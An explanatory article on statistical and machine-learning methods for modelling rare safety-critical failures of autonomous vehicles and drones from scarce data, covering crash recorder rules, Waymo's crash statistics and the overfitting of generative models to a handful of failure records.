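# Modelling Rare Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Systems from Scarce Data

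## What counts as a rare failure and what the logs record

Autonomous systems are machines, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots, that sense their surroundings and choose their own movements with little or no human control. They usually work, so when one fails badly, investigators may have thousands of hours of records from normal operation and only a few seconds that show the failure developing. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and its comparison with human drivers implies about three crashes with serious injuries over that distance.

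Failure modelling is the attempt to draw general conclusions from very few events. It uses statistics, machine learning and simulation to help engineers understand past failures and prevent future ones.

### Failures, near misses and normal operation

A failure is an event that breaks a safety requirement written down beforehand. If a car is required to hit nothing, running into the back of a stopped van is a failure. If a drone is required to follow its commands, it fails when an aileron (the hinged surface on a wing that rolls the aircraft) jams and the drone rolls away from the angle its autopilot commanded, even if it later lands intact. If a warehouse robot is required to stay upright, it fails when it brakes with a tall load and tips over, even if all its parts were working.

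A near miss is an event that came close to a collision by a stated measure but did not become one. A common measure on roads is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. A car moving at 10 metres a second, 20 metres behind a stopped van, has a time to collision of two seconds. If the car brakes late, that time might fall to 1.2 seconds before rising again. An analyst would count this as a near miss with a threshold of 1.5 seconds but not with a threshold of 1 second.

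Nominal data are the records of normal operation. Failure data, which some papers call target data, are the few records from during or just before failures. *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,235 nominal data points from ten flights and 58 failure data points from a single flight, all from ALFA, a public collection of drone flights. That ratio is nearly forty to one, even though ALFA's makers assembled it for the study of failures, and it would be far higher in a working fleet.

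Investigators also have to decide where the nominal part of a log ends. The point may be obvious when an aileron jams, but if a crash grew out of a misjudgement ten seconds earlier, two competent investigators could choose different points and end up with different amounts of failure data.

### What a log holds

A log is a set of time series. Some are sensor data, such as camera images, radar returns, laser distance measurements, wheel speeds and satellite positions. Others are the software's estimates, such as where the vehicle is, which objects surround it and where they are heading. The rest are commands to the steering, brakes or motors, usually alongside a measurement of what the machine then did.

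An investigator locates a fault by comparing these streams. If a pedestrian is visible in the camera images but missing from the list of detected objects, the perception software failed. If she is on the list but no brake command followed, the fault is in planning. If a brake command was sent but the wheels did not slow, that suggests a hardware fault.

Only the short part of the log recorded while the cause was acting helps explain a failure. Well before the failure, the machine was running normally, so that part of the log repeats what the nominal data already contain. After the impact, the sensors mostly record the consequences. The length of the useful interval is partly an empirical question.

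Ordinary cars provide the best-documented example of what logs record. An event data recorder stores technical information from immediately before and during a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, does not require manufacturers to fit one but specifies what it must capture if they do. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles of model year 2021 had a recorder that met its rules. The recorder holds recent readings in temporary memory and writes them to permanent memory when a crash occurs, using capacitors for power in case the crash has cut off the battery. The trigger is usually a preset level of severity or a crash hard enough to fire an airbag, so a near miss normally leaves no record.

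The rule dating from 2006 required five seconds of data before the crash at two samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule of December 2024, raised this to twenty seconds at ten samples a second. Counting the initial sample, that takes each channel from 11 readings to 201. The change covers seven channels:

- speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake is on, which every recorder must store;
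- engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering input, which fall under the rule only if the recorder stores them.

A recorder with all seven goes from 77 numbers per crash to 1,407, still fewer than the pixels in a small thumbnail image.

The choice of twenty seconds is based on a study that Virginia Tech researchers did for the agency. They first checked crash records and found that the five-second window missed the start of evasive steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of road departures. They then measured how long drivers' actions before an event lasted, using studies that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving for much longer stretches.

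| Type of event | Median duration | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | 12.6–15.1 s | 16.0–18.6 s |
| Road departure | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

The ranges for intersections reflect the number of lanes. At two samples a second, a driver can press and release the brake between readings without it appearing in the log.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, objected that the study had measured driver behaviour rather than the causes of crashes, and that the extra seconds would almost always show a car in steady running. General Motors considered eight seconds more than enough. NHTSA replied that driver error causes so many crashes that the driver's actions are the right thing to record. A longer window mostly adds data that look nominal, but it helps in the minority of crashes where the trouble began early.

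For autonomous systems, the larger gap is in what the channels measure. Several commenters asked for data on driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, but the agency ruled the request outside the scope of the change. Under the new rule, an investigator can see that a car braked late but not how its software classified the obstacle.

The longer records will also take years to arrive. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the original September 2027 deadline with a phase-in after manufacturers petitioned for more time. A quarter of each manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

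### Private logs and public reports

The developers of self-driving vehicles keep far richer logs than this. NHTSA's public page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes automated driving systems as typically having multiple sensors and cameras and relatively advanced recording. Companies mostly keep these logs private, but accident investigations occasionally make parts of them public, as happened after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

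US rules make public a summary of each reported crash. The current rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under at least some conditions, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. A crash falls under the order if the system was engaged at any time in the thirty seconds before it. The company has five days to report a crash that killed anyone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away, and many crashes with only property damage go into monthly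 reports.

The order's broad definition of a crash includes cases where the vehicle touched nothing but allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, for example by braking suddenly. Such an event could appear in the public files as a crash but leave no trace in the vehicle's event data recorder, so it helps to check which requirement the failures in a dataset violated.

NHTSA's published files include the make and model, the month, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a written narrative, but no sensor streams. Companies may claim confidentiality for the three fields that are arguably most useful to a modeller trying to identify the cause: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

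Counts from these files are hard to interpret as well. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data learns of more crashes than one that waits for owners to complain, so it reports more. Companies also don't have to disclose how far their vehicles travelled. Commenters asked NHTSA to add near misses and mileage, but the agency declined both in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It cited the burden on companies and said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support like-for-like comparison. The agency expects about 9,600 submissions a year, including updates. The public currently gets thousands of crash summaries a year but very few actual logs. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so the terms may change.

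### Four tasks that need different data

Research on scarce failure data may have any of four goals, and a method that suits one can be useless for another.

Inferring the cause of a recorded failure means working backwards from the logged data to conditions that were not logged, such as the state of a damaged wing. This requires a detailed record of the failure and an account of how the machine normally responds, which nominal data can supply. Dawson and colleagues work on this problem and note that it has received little attention compared with predicting failures in simulation or detecting them as they happen.

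Engineers can generate more failures like the recorded one to use as test cases, either by sampling from a statistical model of the real failures or by searching for them in a simulator. Dawson and colleagues point out that simulation methods assume one can produce and label as many new failures as needed, whereas someone working from real events has a small, fixed number. However, simulated failures are only as realistic as the simulator.

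To estimate how often failures occur, an analyst needs a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as miles or flight hours, for the same machines in similar conditions. Detailed sensor data are not essential. The public crash files supply a count but not the exposure, so an analyst cannot calculate failure rates from them without outside information.

Detecting a failure as it begins requires a live data stream and a lot of nominal data from which a program can learn normal behaviour. The program may not need examples of failures for training, but testing requires some to estimate how many failures it would miss.

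The jammed aileron shows how these differ. A detector could raise an alarm within a second because the drone's roll looks odd, without identifying the jammed part. A simulator could produce a thousand jams of every severity. Neither would show whether jams happen once per hundred flights or once per million.

### The statistical vocabulary in one example

Suppose an aileron is healthy, half effective or dead. No sensor measures its condition directly, so the condition is a latent variable, a quantity missing from the log that an analyst must infer. The autopilot commands a roll of 10 degrees a second. A healthy aileron would produce about 10, a half-effective one about 5 and a dead one about 0, but wind shifts each reading up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of about 3 degrees a second. The logged roll rate is 4 degrees a second.

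The likelihood is how probable that reading is under each condition. A reading of 4 fits a half-effective aileron best, a dead one less well and a healthy one worst. The prior is what the analyst believed before seeing the reading. Suppose past flights suggest the aileron is healthy 98 percent of the time, half effective 1.5 percent and dead 0.5 percent. For each condition, the analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. This gives the posterior, the distribution over the latent variable given the data. The table shows the posterior after one, two and three independent readings of 4.

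| Condition | Prior | One reading | Two readings | Three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 98.0% | 89.1% | 55.7% | 15.7% |
| Half effective | 1.5% | 9.5% | 41.7% | 82.1% |
| Dead | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

After one reading, the prior still outweighs the evidence, and the analyst would judge the aileron more likely healthy than not. It takes three independent readings to reverse that judgement. Three readings a tenth of a second apart probably share the same gust, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. The same caution applies to 58 consecutive data points from one flight.

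In symbols, with *z* for the latent variable, *x* for the observation and *y* for known context such as the command, the rule is:

p(z | x, y) ∝ p(x | z, y) × p(z)

In Dawson and colleagues' drone problem, *y* is the current and commanded state of the aircraft, *x* is its next state, and *z* is a set of 21 numbers that govern how its orientation changes. There are too many combinations of these numbers to list in a table, so researchers train a flexible model to approximate the posterior.

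A generative model is a model of a probability distribution that can generate new examples. Here, we would draw a condition from the posterior, compute the roll it produces, and add random wind to simulate a plausible new flight.

Such a model can overfit or underfit. It overfits when it fits chance details of its few training examples, for instance by treating a gust during the recorded failure as part of the fault. It underfits when it stays too close to the prior and describes a damaged drone as nearly healthy, much as the analyst did after a single reading. Teams usually catch either error by testing the model on failures left out of training, but a team with only one recorded failure has none to set aside.

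## How much data rare failures require in theory

Estimating a failure rate requires only counts of failures and miles driven, but when failures are rare, even that takes a surprising amount of driving.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a failure. Its true failure rate might be zero, or it might be slightly higher and the fleet was lucky. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, an analyst sets that chance to 5 percent and solves for λ:

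e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, seeing no events in *n* miles or flights gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the event rate. A drone operator with 3,000 uneventful flights can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 flights. The multiplier of 3 rises to 4.6 at 99 percent confidence and falls to 0.7 at 50 percent, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

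*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, is the best-known use of this reasoning. It estimates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Solving the rule for distance gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

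The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if no one dies. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 percent chance of none, so it would probably fail the test. Allowing one death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and allowing three raises it to 711 million.

Engineers have to choose the permitted number of failures before they start testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, find the same zero-failure formula in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in a vehicle is broken. In the test they derive from it, a failure before the target distance ends the attempt. Engineers can't keep driving until the average looks better, because each extension gives an unsafe system another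 chance to pass by luck.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to measure a failure rate and to show an improvement on human drivers. All the distances below assume 95 percent confidence. The distance in the last row also assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
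|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the random variation in failure counts. With *x* observed failures, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20 percent therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures, and safer cars have to drive more miles to produce that many.

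The distances still hold, but the fleet sizes in RAND's report are out of date. Waymo added 50.7 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, more than twice what RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year. Waymo was carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could establish safety before the public used the cars. Even at Waymo's pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take more than forty years.

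### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo's record shows how much can be learned from a very small count when the fleet is large. For the 220.6 million miles to the end of March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94.05 percent. Dividing 47 by 0.9405 gives about 50 expected crashes for human drivers, so Waymo had three. The update to the end of June gives 271.3 million miles, 55 fewer crashes and a reduction of 94.82 percent, which implies 58 expected crashes and again three actual ones. The percentages for individual cities suggest that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

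The fleet had three such crashes, but a fleet with the same underlying risk could have had one or six. The standard way to express this uncertainty is an exact Poisson interval, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. The interval's lower limit is the average count at which three or more events would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the average count at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For three events, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77.

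Over 271.3 million miles, that range is equivalent to 0.2 to 3.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles. The upper limit is fourteen times the lower one, so this is an imprecise estimate of Waymo's rate. It is still good enough for the comparison with human drivers, because even 8.8 crashes would be 85 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 58. The same calculation for less severe crashes, using counts implied by Waymo's published reductions, gives much narrower intervals.

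| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6–8.8 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 63–100 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157–212 |

These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, not for errors in the human benchmark or in how crashes were classified. With a count of three, adding or removing one crash changes the estimate by a third. Waymo takes injury severity from police reports, which it obtains through public records requests, and marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. Waymo (2025) also reported that an earlier download had mistakenly left eight injury crashes unmarked. Its downloadable files list each crash with its federal report number, so outsiders can check the classification.

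Raw federal crash reports need even more care. Researchers at IIHS, a US insurance-industry institute, discarded about a quarter of the crashes that driverless-car companies reported from 2021 to 2024, according to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash took place.

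Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles but still not enough to assess its death rate, because that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and does not compare them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

Modelling the causes of crashes is much harder with so little data. Three crashes provide at most three examples, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its car may have done nothing wrong in some of them. If one type of software error causes a fifth of all serious crashes, there is a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that a sample of three will include none caused by that error. Even a cause of 63 percent of serious crashes would be missing from about one such sample in twenty.

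Including milder crashes adds data, but some types of crash remain rare. Of the 183 crashes with any reported injury over 271 million miles, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, seven involved pedestrians and two involved no other road user. An engineer studying how the car misjudges pedestrians would therefore have only seven cases. Collecting thirty serious crashes at the present rate would take about 2.7 billion miles.

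### The curse of rarity

Machine learning has a related difficulty, which Liu and Feng (2022) describe mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They start from the premise that most driving data contain almost no information about the events that matter for safety. As those events become rarer, the useful signal shrinks while the noise from the rest of the data stays.

They distinguish this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which is about the number of variables. Covering one variable at ten levels takes ten measurements, but covering every combination of ten such variables takes ten billion. Deep learning has handled such problems well, including the board game Go, where a program can play as many informative games as training requires. Driving also has many variables, but informative events are scarce.

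The argument concerns how a neural network learns. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to improve its average score on the data. For each sample *x*, the computer calculates a gradient, *X*, which measures how a small change in the parameters would change the score on that sample. It then averages the gradients to decide which way to move. The ordinary estimate of the average uses all *n* samples:

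μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ

Liu and Feng divide the samples into normal events, *A*, and critical events, *B*. They assume that the gradients from normal events average to zero, so that only critical events contribute to the true gradient. That suggests a second estimate, which replaces every normal sample's gradient with zero:

μ₂ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ · 1_B(xᵢ)

Here 1_B equals 1 for a critical event and 0 for a normal one. Their theorem has three parts. Both estimates are correct on average, μ₂ never has a larger variance than μ₁, and, under one further assumption, its variance is smaller by at least a factor of ρ, the proportion of samples that are critical:

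σ₂² ≤ ρ σ₁²

If one sample in a million is critical, the variance of μ₂ is at most a millionth of that of μ₁. This also assumes that the squared gradient is independent of whether the event is critical, so E[X² · 1_B] = ρE[X²], where ρ is the fraction of samples that are critical. The variance σ₂² then equals ρE[X²] − μ², where μ is the true gradient. Since ρ is at most 1, σ₂² is at most ρ(E[X²] − μ²), which equals ρσ₁².

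Suppose, for example, that one sample in 1,000 is critical. Each normal sample pushes a parameter up or down by 1 at random, and each critical sample pushes it up by 1. The true average push is 0.001. With a million samples, the standard error of μ₁ is also about 0.001, so the noise is as large as the signal and the parameter will often move the wrong way. The standard error of μ₂ is about 0.00003, or 3 percent of the signal. Matching that with μ₁ would take a billion samples.

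However, μ₂ reaches an error of 3 percent only because the million samples include about 1,000 critical ones. With three critical samples, the error would be about 58 percent. Ignoring normal data removes noise, but finding the critical events still takes enough driving or simulation.

The independence assumption is also quite strong, because it requires gradients from normal and critical events to have the same average size, even though those from normal events cancel out. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the beginning of training, when the network has random parameters and handles everything badly. A partly trained network probably handles normal traffic well, so normal samples produce small gradients and there is less noise to remove. If every normal sample has a gradient of zero, μ₁ and μ₂ are identical. The factor of ρ is therefore best read as the gain under favourable conditions.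 The weaker result, that μ₂ is no noisier than μ₁, doesn't need independence.

Both results hold only if the normal gradients cancel. That is plausible if the score measures only crashes, but a car also has to learn to stay in its lane and reach its destination, and it learns much of that from normal driving.

Choosing the critical events is also a problem. According to Liu and Feng, a network trained to reduce crashes has to learn from successful escapes as well as from failures. For example, if the training set contains only cases where a car hit a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, it has many penalties but no examples of the braking that would have avoided the collision. Near misses supply those examples. Liu and Feng would also leave out the uneventful early part of a crash recording, since it may contain no useful gradient, but it is again hard to decide where the normal part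 of a log ends.

They suggest three ways forward: training on critical events, inferring rare events from normal data using physics or other knowledge, and making critical events less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors that detect traffic around corners. The third would make driving safer but leave even fewer failures to study.

Their description of the industry is out of date. In 2022 they wrote that no company offered a commercial vehicle that could drive itself without human help under defined conditions, and that autonomous vehicles were still much less safe than human drivers. By July 2026, anyone could hail a driverless Waymo in more than ten cities, and its crash record was far better than the human benchmark. The mathematics does not depend on the state of the industry, and Waymo's low crash rate makes the shortage of failure data worse, because a fleet that crashed as often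 as human drivers would have produced 58 serious crashes to learn from.

### Why old failures may not count

Pooling data from more places and a longer period can increase a small count. Waymo combines all its driverless miles across software and hardware versions, arguing that dividing them would weaken the statistics. It notes that recent miles make up most of the total and that studies of emergency braking commonly combine several manufacturers' systems.

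Without pooling, the data from one city can be too sparse to show that a system is safer than human drivers. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where it had driven 8.6 million miles by June. By the rule of three, having no serious crashes over that distance rules out only rates above about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22 there. Human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

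Pooling data over time carries a different risk, because the Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate and a software update can change it. If engineers fix the cause of each serious crash, the pooled rate will be too high for the current software. If an update introduces a new fault, the pooled rate may be too low, because it includes millions of miles driven before the fault existed. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small design changes can shift a system's behaviour enough to make earlier data unrepresentative.

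Discarding the old data raises the upper bound on the crash rate, though. Suppose Waymo had installed entirely new software at the end of March 2026. The implied count of serious crashes did not rise over the next 50.7 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5.9 per 100 million miles for the new software. Using all 271.3 million miles, with three crashes, gives a bound of 2.9 at the same confidence level, but this may not apply to the new software because most of those miles were driven with the old software.

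As a compromise, Bayesian statistics can use the older software's record as the prior and update it with the new miles, but Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for deciding how much weight to give the old record. Even with no old data, replacing a flat prior with Jeffreys' prior, a common default that puts more weight on rates near zero, reduces the 3 in the rule of three to 1.9. RAND's 275 million miles would fall to 176 million with no new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until researchers agree on a way to include earlier evidence.

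Software updates affect models of why failures happen more than estimates of how often they happen. An old crash still counts toward the failure rate, but if engineers have since rewritten the software that misinterpreted the scene, a model fitted to that crash describes an error the current car may no longer make. Data on physical faults is probably less affected by updates. A jammed aileron changes the forces on a drone in much the same way under any version of the autopilot, although a new version may respond to the jam differently.

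## Why flexible models misfit a handful of failures

Even when an old failure still applies to the current machine, someone has to infer its cause from very few records. Dawson and colleagues treat this as a Bayesian inverse problem, in which they use the log to infer a posterior over the conditions that could have produced it.

From many nominal records and only *N* failure records, they try to learn a distribution *q* over the latent variable *z* that approximates this posterior:

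q(z) ≈ p(z | x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N)

Dawson and colleagues represent *q* with a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns simple random noise into a complex distribution through an invertible function. Because each output comes from exactly one input, the flow can calculate the probability density of any example as well as generate new ones. The distribution can take almost any shape, which helps when data are plentiful but makes the flow more likely to misfit a small dataset.

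### The evidence lower bound

Since the exact posterior is usually out of reach, researchers train *q* to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For one record, it is the average, over values of *z* drawn from *q*, of three terms:

log p(x | z, y) + log p(z) − log q(z)

The first term is high when *q* puts its probability on conditions that make the logged data probable. The second is high when *q* puts its probability on conditions that were plausible beforehand. The third is high when *q* spreads its probability widely. Without the third term, the best *q* would be a single spike at the best-scoring condition.

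On average, the last two terms equal the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between *q* and the prior, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The ELBO is therefore the fit to the data minus this divergence. The table shows the ELBO for the drone that should roll at 10 degrees a second but gives a single reading of 4.

| Candidate for *q* | Fit | Departure from prior | ELBO |
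|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (98% healthy) | −3.983 | 0 | −3.983 |
| Certainly half effective | −2.073 | 4.200 | −6.273 |
| The posterior (89.1% healthy) | −3.817 | 0.105 | −3.922 |

A *q* that puts all its probability on a half-effective aileron fits the reading best but departs too far from the prior. The posterior has the highest ELBO, −3.922, which is the logarithm of the reading's overall probability density, or evidence. The ELBO is called a lower bound because no other *q* can exceed this value.

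With several records, Dawson and colleagues' printed formula averages the ELBO over them, but the full posterior requires summing the fit terms. Three independent readings of 4 should cut the probability of a healthy aileron to 15.7 percent, but maximising the average leaves it at 89.1 percent, the same as after one reading. Discounting the extra readings this way is arguably sensible when they are consecutive points from one flight, but too cautious when they come from separate failures.

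### Why the best fit is a row of spikes

Dawson and colleagues' first lemma concerns an easier task, in which the analyst observes *z* directly for each failure and only has to learn its distribution. Maximum likelihood chooses the density that makes the observed values most probable. A density must integrate to 1, and probability placed away from the data doesn't raise the likelihood, so a completely flexible model puts infinitely narrow spikes on the data points. The lemma assumes that the density can't rise or fall more steeply than some limit *L*, which gives the spikes some width.

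Suppose four cars crashed because their brakes responded 2, 5, 9 and 14 tenths of a second late. In one dimension, the best-fitting density is a triangular tent over each delay, with a quarter of the probability in each. A tent of height *a* and slope *L* has area a²/L. With *N* failures, each tent has area 1/N, so a = √(L/N). For *L* = 1 and *N* = 4, each tent is 0.5 high and extends 0.5 to either side. A delay of 7 therefore has no probability under this model, although the failures at 5 and 9 make it look plausible.

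This result requires that the tents don't overlap, so the points here must be at least 1 apart. As data accumulate, the tents merge into a smoother curve. *Variational Analysis of Constrained M-Estimators* (2017) proves that, for a broad class of densities with such a slope limit, the best fit approaches the true density, or the closest one the constraints allow.

Replacing the delay of 14 with one of 18 moves one of the four tents by 4 and leaves the other three in place. The Wasserstein distance measures such a change by how much probability must move and how far. The first-order version multiplies the probability moved by the distance, giving ¼ × 4 = 1, or d/N when one of N delays moves by *d*. The second-order version averages the squared distance and takes the square root, giving √(¼ × 16) = 2, or d/√N.

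Dawson and colleagues name the second-order distance in their lemma, but the bound they give, d/N, is for the first-order distance. Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, also use the first-order distance and bound the effect of moving one data point by d/N. The second-order distance can be as large as d/√N, although it is smaller when shifting several data points a little gives a lower total squared distance than moving one a long way. The lemma's practical conclusion still holds, because each failure has more influence when there are fewer of them.

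However, a bell curve of fixed width, centred on the average delay, would also move by 1 when the average rose from 7.5 to 8.5, so the distance alone doesn't show that a model has overfitted. The more serious problem is that the model assigns zero probability to the gaps between the tents, where most future failures would fall.

The lemma also doesn't carry over directly to the drone, whose latent variable is not in the log. Dawson and colleagues state that similar results hold for the ELBO, but they prove only the maximum-likelihood case. The ELBO has a term that discourages spikes, so overfitting with it depends more on the assumed noise. If the analyst set the wind's standard deviation at 0.5 degrees a second instead of 3, a single reading of 4 caused by a gust would make a half-effective aileron seem practically certain.

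### When trained networks start copying

A real network may never reach the best fit, because engineers stop training first. The clearest evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained these models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the set. The models began to reproduce their training images after about 300 steps for each photograph in the set.

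With 1,000 photographs, copying would begin at around 300,000 steps, leaving plenty of time to stop training after the images become good. With about 330, copying would begin just as the images become good. With 58, the number of points in Dawson and colleagues' failure flight, the same rule puts the start of copying at 17,400 steps, long before the images are good. Using a smaller network didn't help, at least between one and sixteen million parameters, because it delayed good images and copying by the same factor. The threshold for drone data would surely differ, but early stopping probably works least well when there are very few failures to train on.

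Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that large image generators avoid copying their training images mainly because training stops early. They also point out that a generator that fits its training set perfectly can only produce copies, whereas a network that labels images can fit every training label and still label new images well. In their experiments, common measures of image quality gave nearly the same scores against training images as against unseen ones, even after the model had begun copying. The loss on unseen images did reveal the change, but measuring it requires examples kept out of training.

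Normalizing flows can also get worse with more training. *Temporal Normalizing Flows* (2019) describes a test on 500 randomly moving particles whose true distribution was known. When a flow was trained on one moment alone, its likelihood kept improving while its error against the true distribution grew. Linking successive moments in a single model largely stopped this.

### Averaging over resampled failures

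A common remedy for unstable models is bootstrapping. From *N* data points, the analyst draws *N* at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and trains a model on this sample. Repeating this and averaging the models gives an ensemble that should depend less on any one point.

Dawson and colleagues' second lemma is that averaging models fitted to resampled data achieves nothing when data are sparse. Each resampled model has spikes at the points in its sample. Since each failure appears once per sample on average, the average of many models has the same spikes as the original model.

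The proof is flawed because it stacks two tents wherever a failure appears twice, which doubles the slope and exceeds the limit *L*. The best fit there is a single tent with twice the area, √2 times as tall and √2 times as wide. For the four braking delays, correcting this lowers the averaged peaks by about 19 percent and extends their bases up to 1 on either side instead of 0.5. A delay of 7 still has zero probability. In the drone problem, which has 21 dimensions, a doubled spike is only 3 percent wider, so the lemma is almost right without the correction.

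It also assumes that every model reaches its own best fit, and the experiments on early stopping give reason to doubt this. Networks that start from different random parameters and stop early may differ in ways that fill some of the gaps. But resampling can't create variety that the data lack. If an analyst resamples the 58 moments of one failed flight, every sample will have the same damage and much the same weather.

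### Borrowing from normal operation

Nominal data are plentiful, so a natural idea is to let them restrain the failure model. In prior regularization, the analyst first fits a model q₀ to the nominal data, then fits the failure model *q* by maximising

ELBO on the failure data − β × KL(q₀, q)

The penalty strength, β, determines how closely the failure model must resemble the nominal one. If β is close to zero, the nominal data have little effect and the model can overfit. If β is very large, the model describes normal operation.

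The penalty is an average over conditions drawn from the nominal model, so it is high when *q* gives those conditions little probability. If the analyst observes *z* directly and the model is completely flexible, the best fit has a simple form:

q = (spikes at the failures + β × q₀) / (1 + β)

The spikes hold 99 percent of the probability when β is 0.01 and half when β is 1, and the rest describes normal operation. No value of β adds probability between two failures unless normal operation lies there. Real flows produce smoother shapes, but the formula shows why such a penalty may mix two distributions without improving the model of failures.

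Dawson and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with an artificial two-dimensional problem. The nominal data are 1,000 points scattered along the upper half of a circle. The failures are 20 points along the lower half of another circle, placed so that each arc's tip touches the middle of the other. In their figure, a model with β = 0.01 fits accidental clumps among the 20 points, while one with β = 1 separates the failure arc poorly from the nominal one. The evidence for this poor separation is mainly visual, because the score on unseen failures was still improving at β = 1, the largest value they tried.

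Analysts normally choose such a setting by testing candidate values on data left out of training. Ruthotto and Treister do this for their penalty. They fit on 80 percent of the points, test on the other 20 percent, and then refit on all of them. Their smallest dataset has 100 points, which leaves 20 for testing. With four failures, only one would be left for testing, and the best β would depend heavily on where that failure fell. An analyst with a single flight could set aside 12 of its 58 points, but those points share the same gusts as the other 46, so a model that treated a gust as damage could still pass the test.

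Medical statisticians face the same choice when they add data from an old trial to a small new one. A standard tool is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the old trial, and a power of 1 counts its data in full (*From priors to performance*, 2026). In *PPD-CPP*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that judging how well the two sources agree is a major challenge in studies of rare diseases.

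The power can be treated as another unknown and learned from the data, but the learned value is too low when the two datasets match. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved for a broad class of regression models that, as data accumulate, the learned power goes to zero if the datasets differ at all but does not go to one if they match perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) gives a formula for the matching case in simple models. By this formula, an analyst who starts with no preference, and so with an average power of 0.5, ends with an average of only 0.6, however large the two datasets are.

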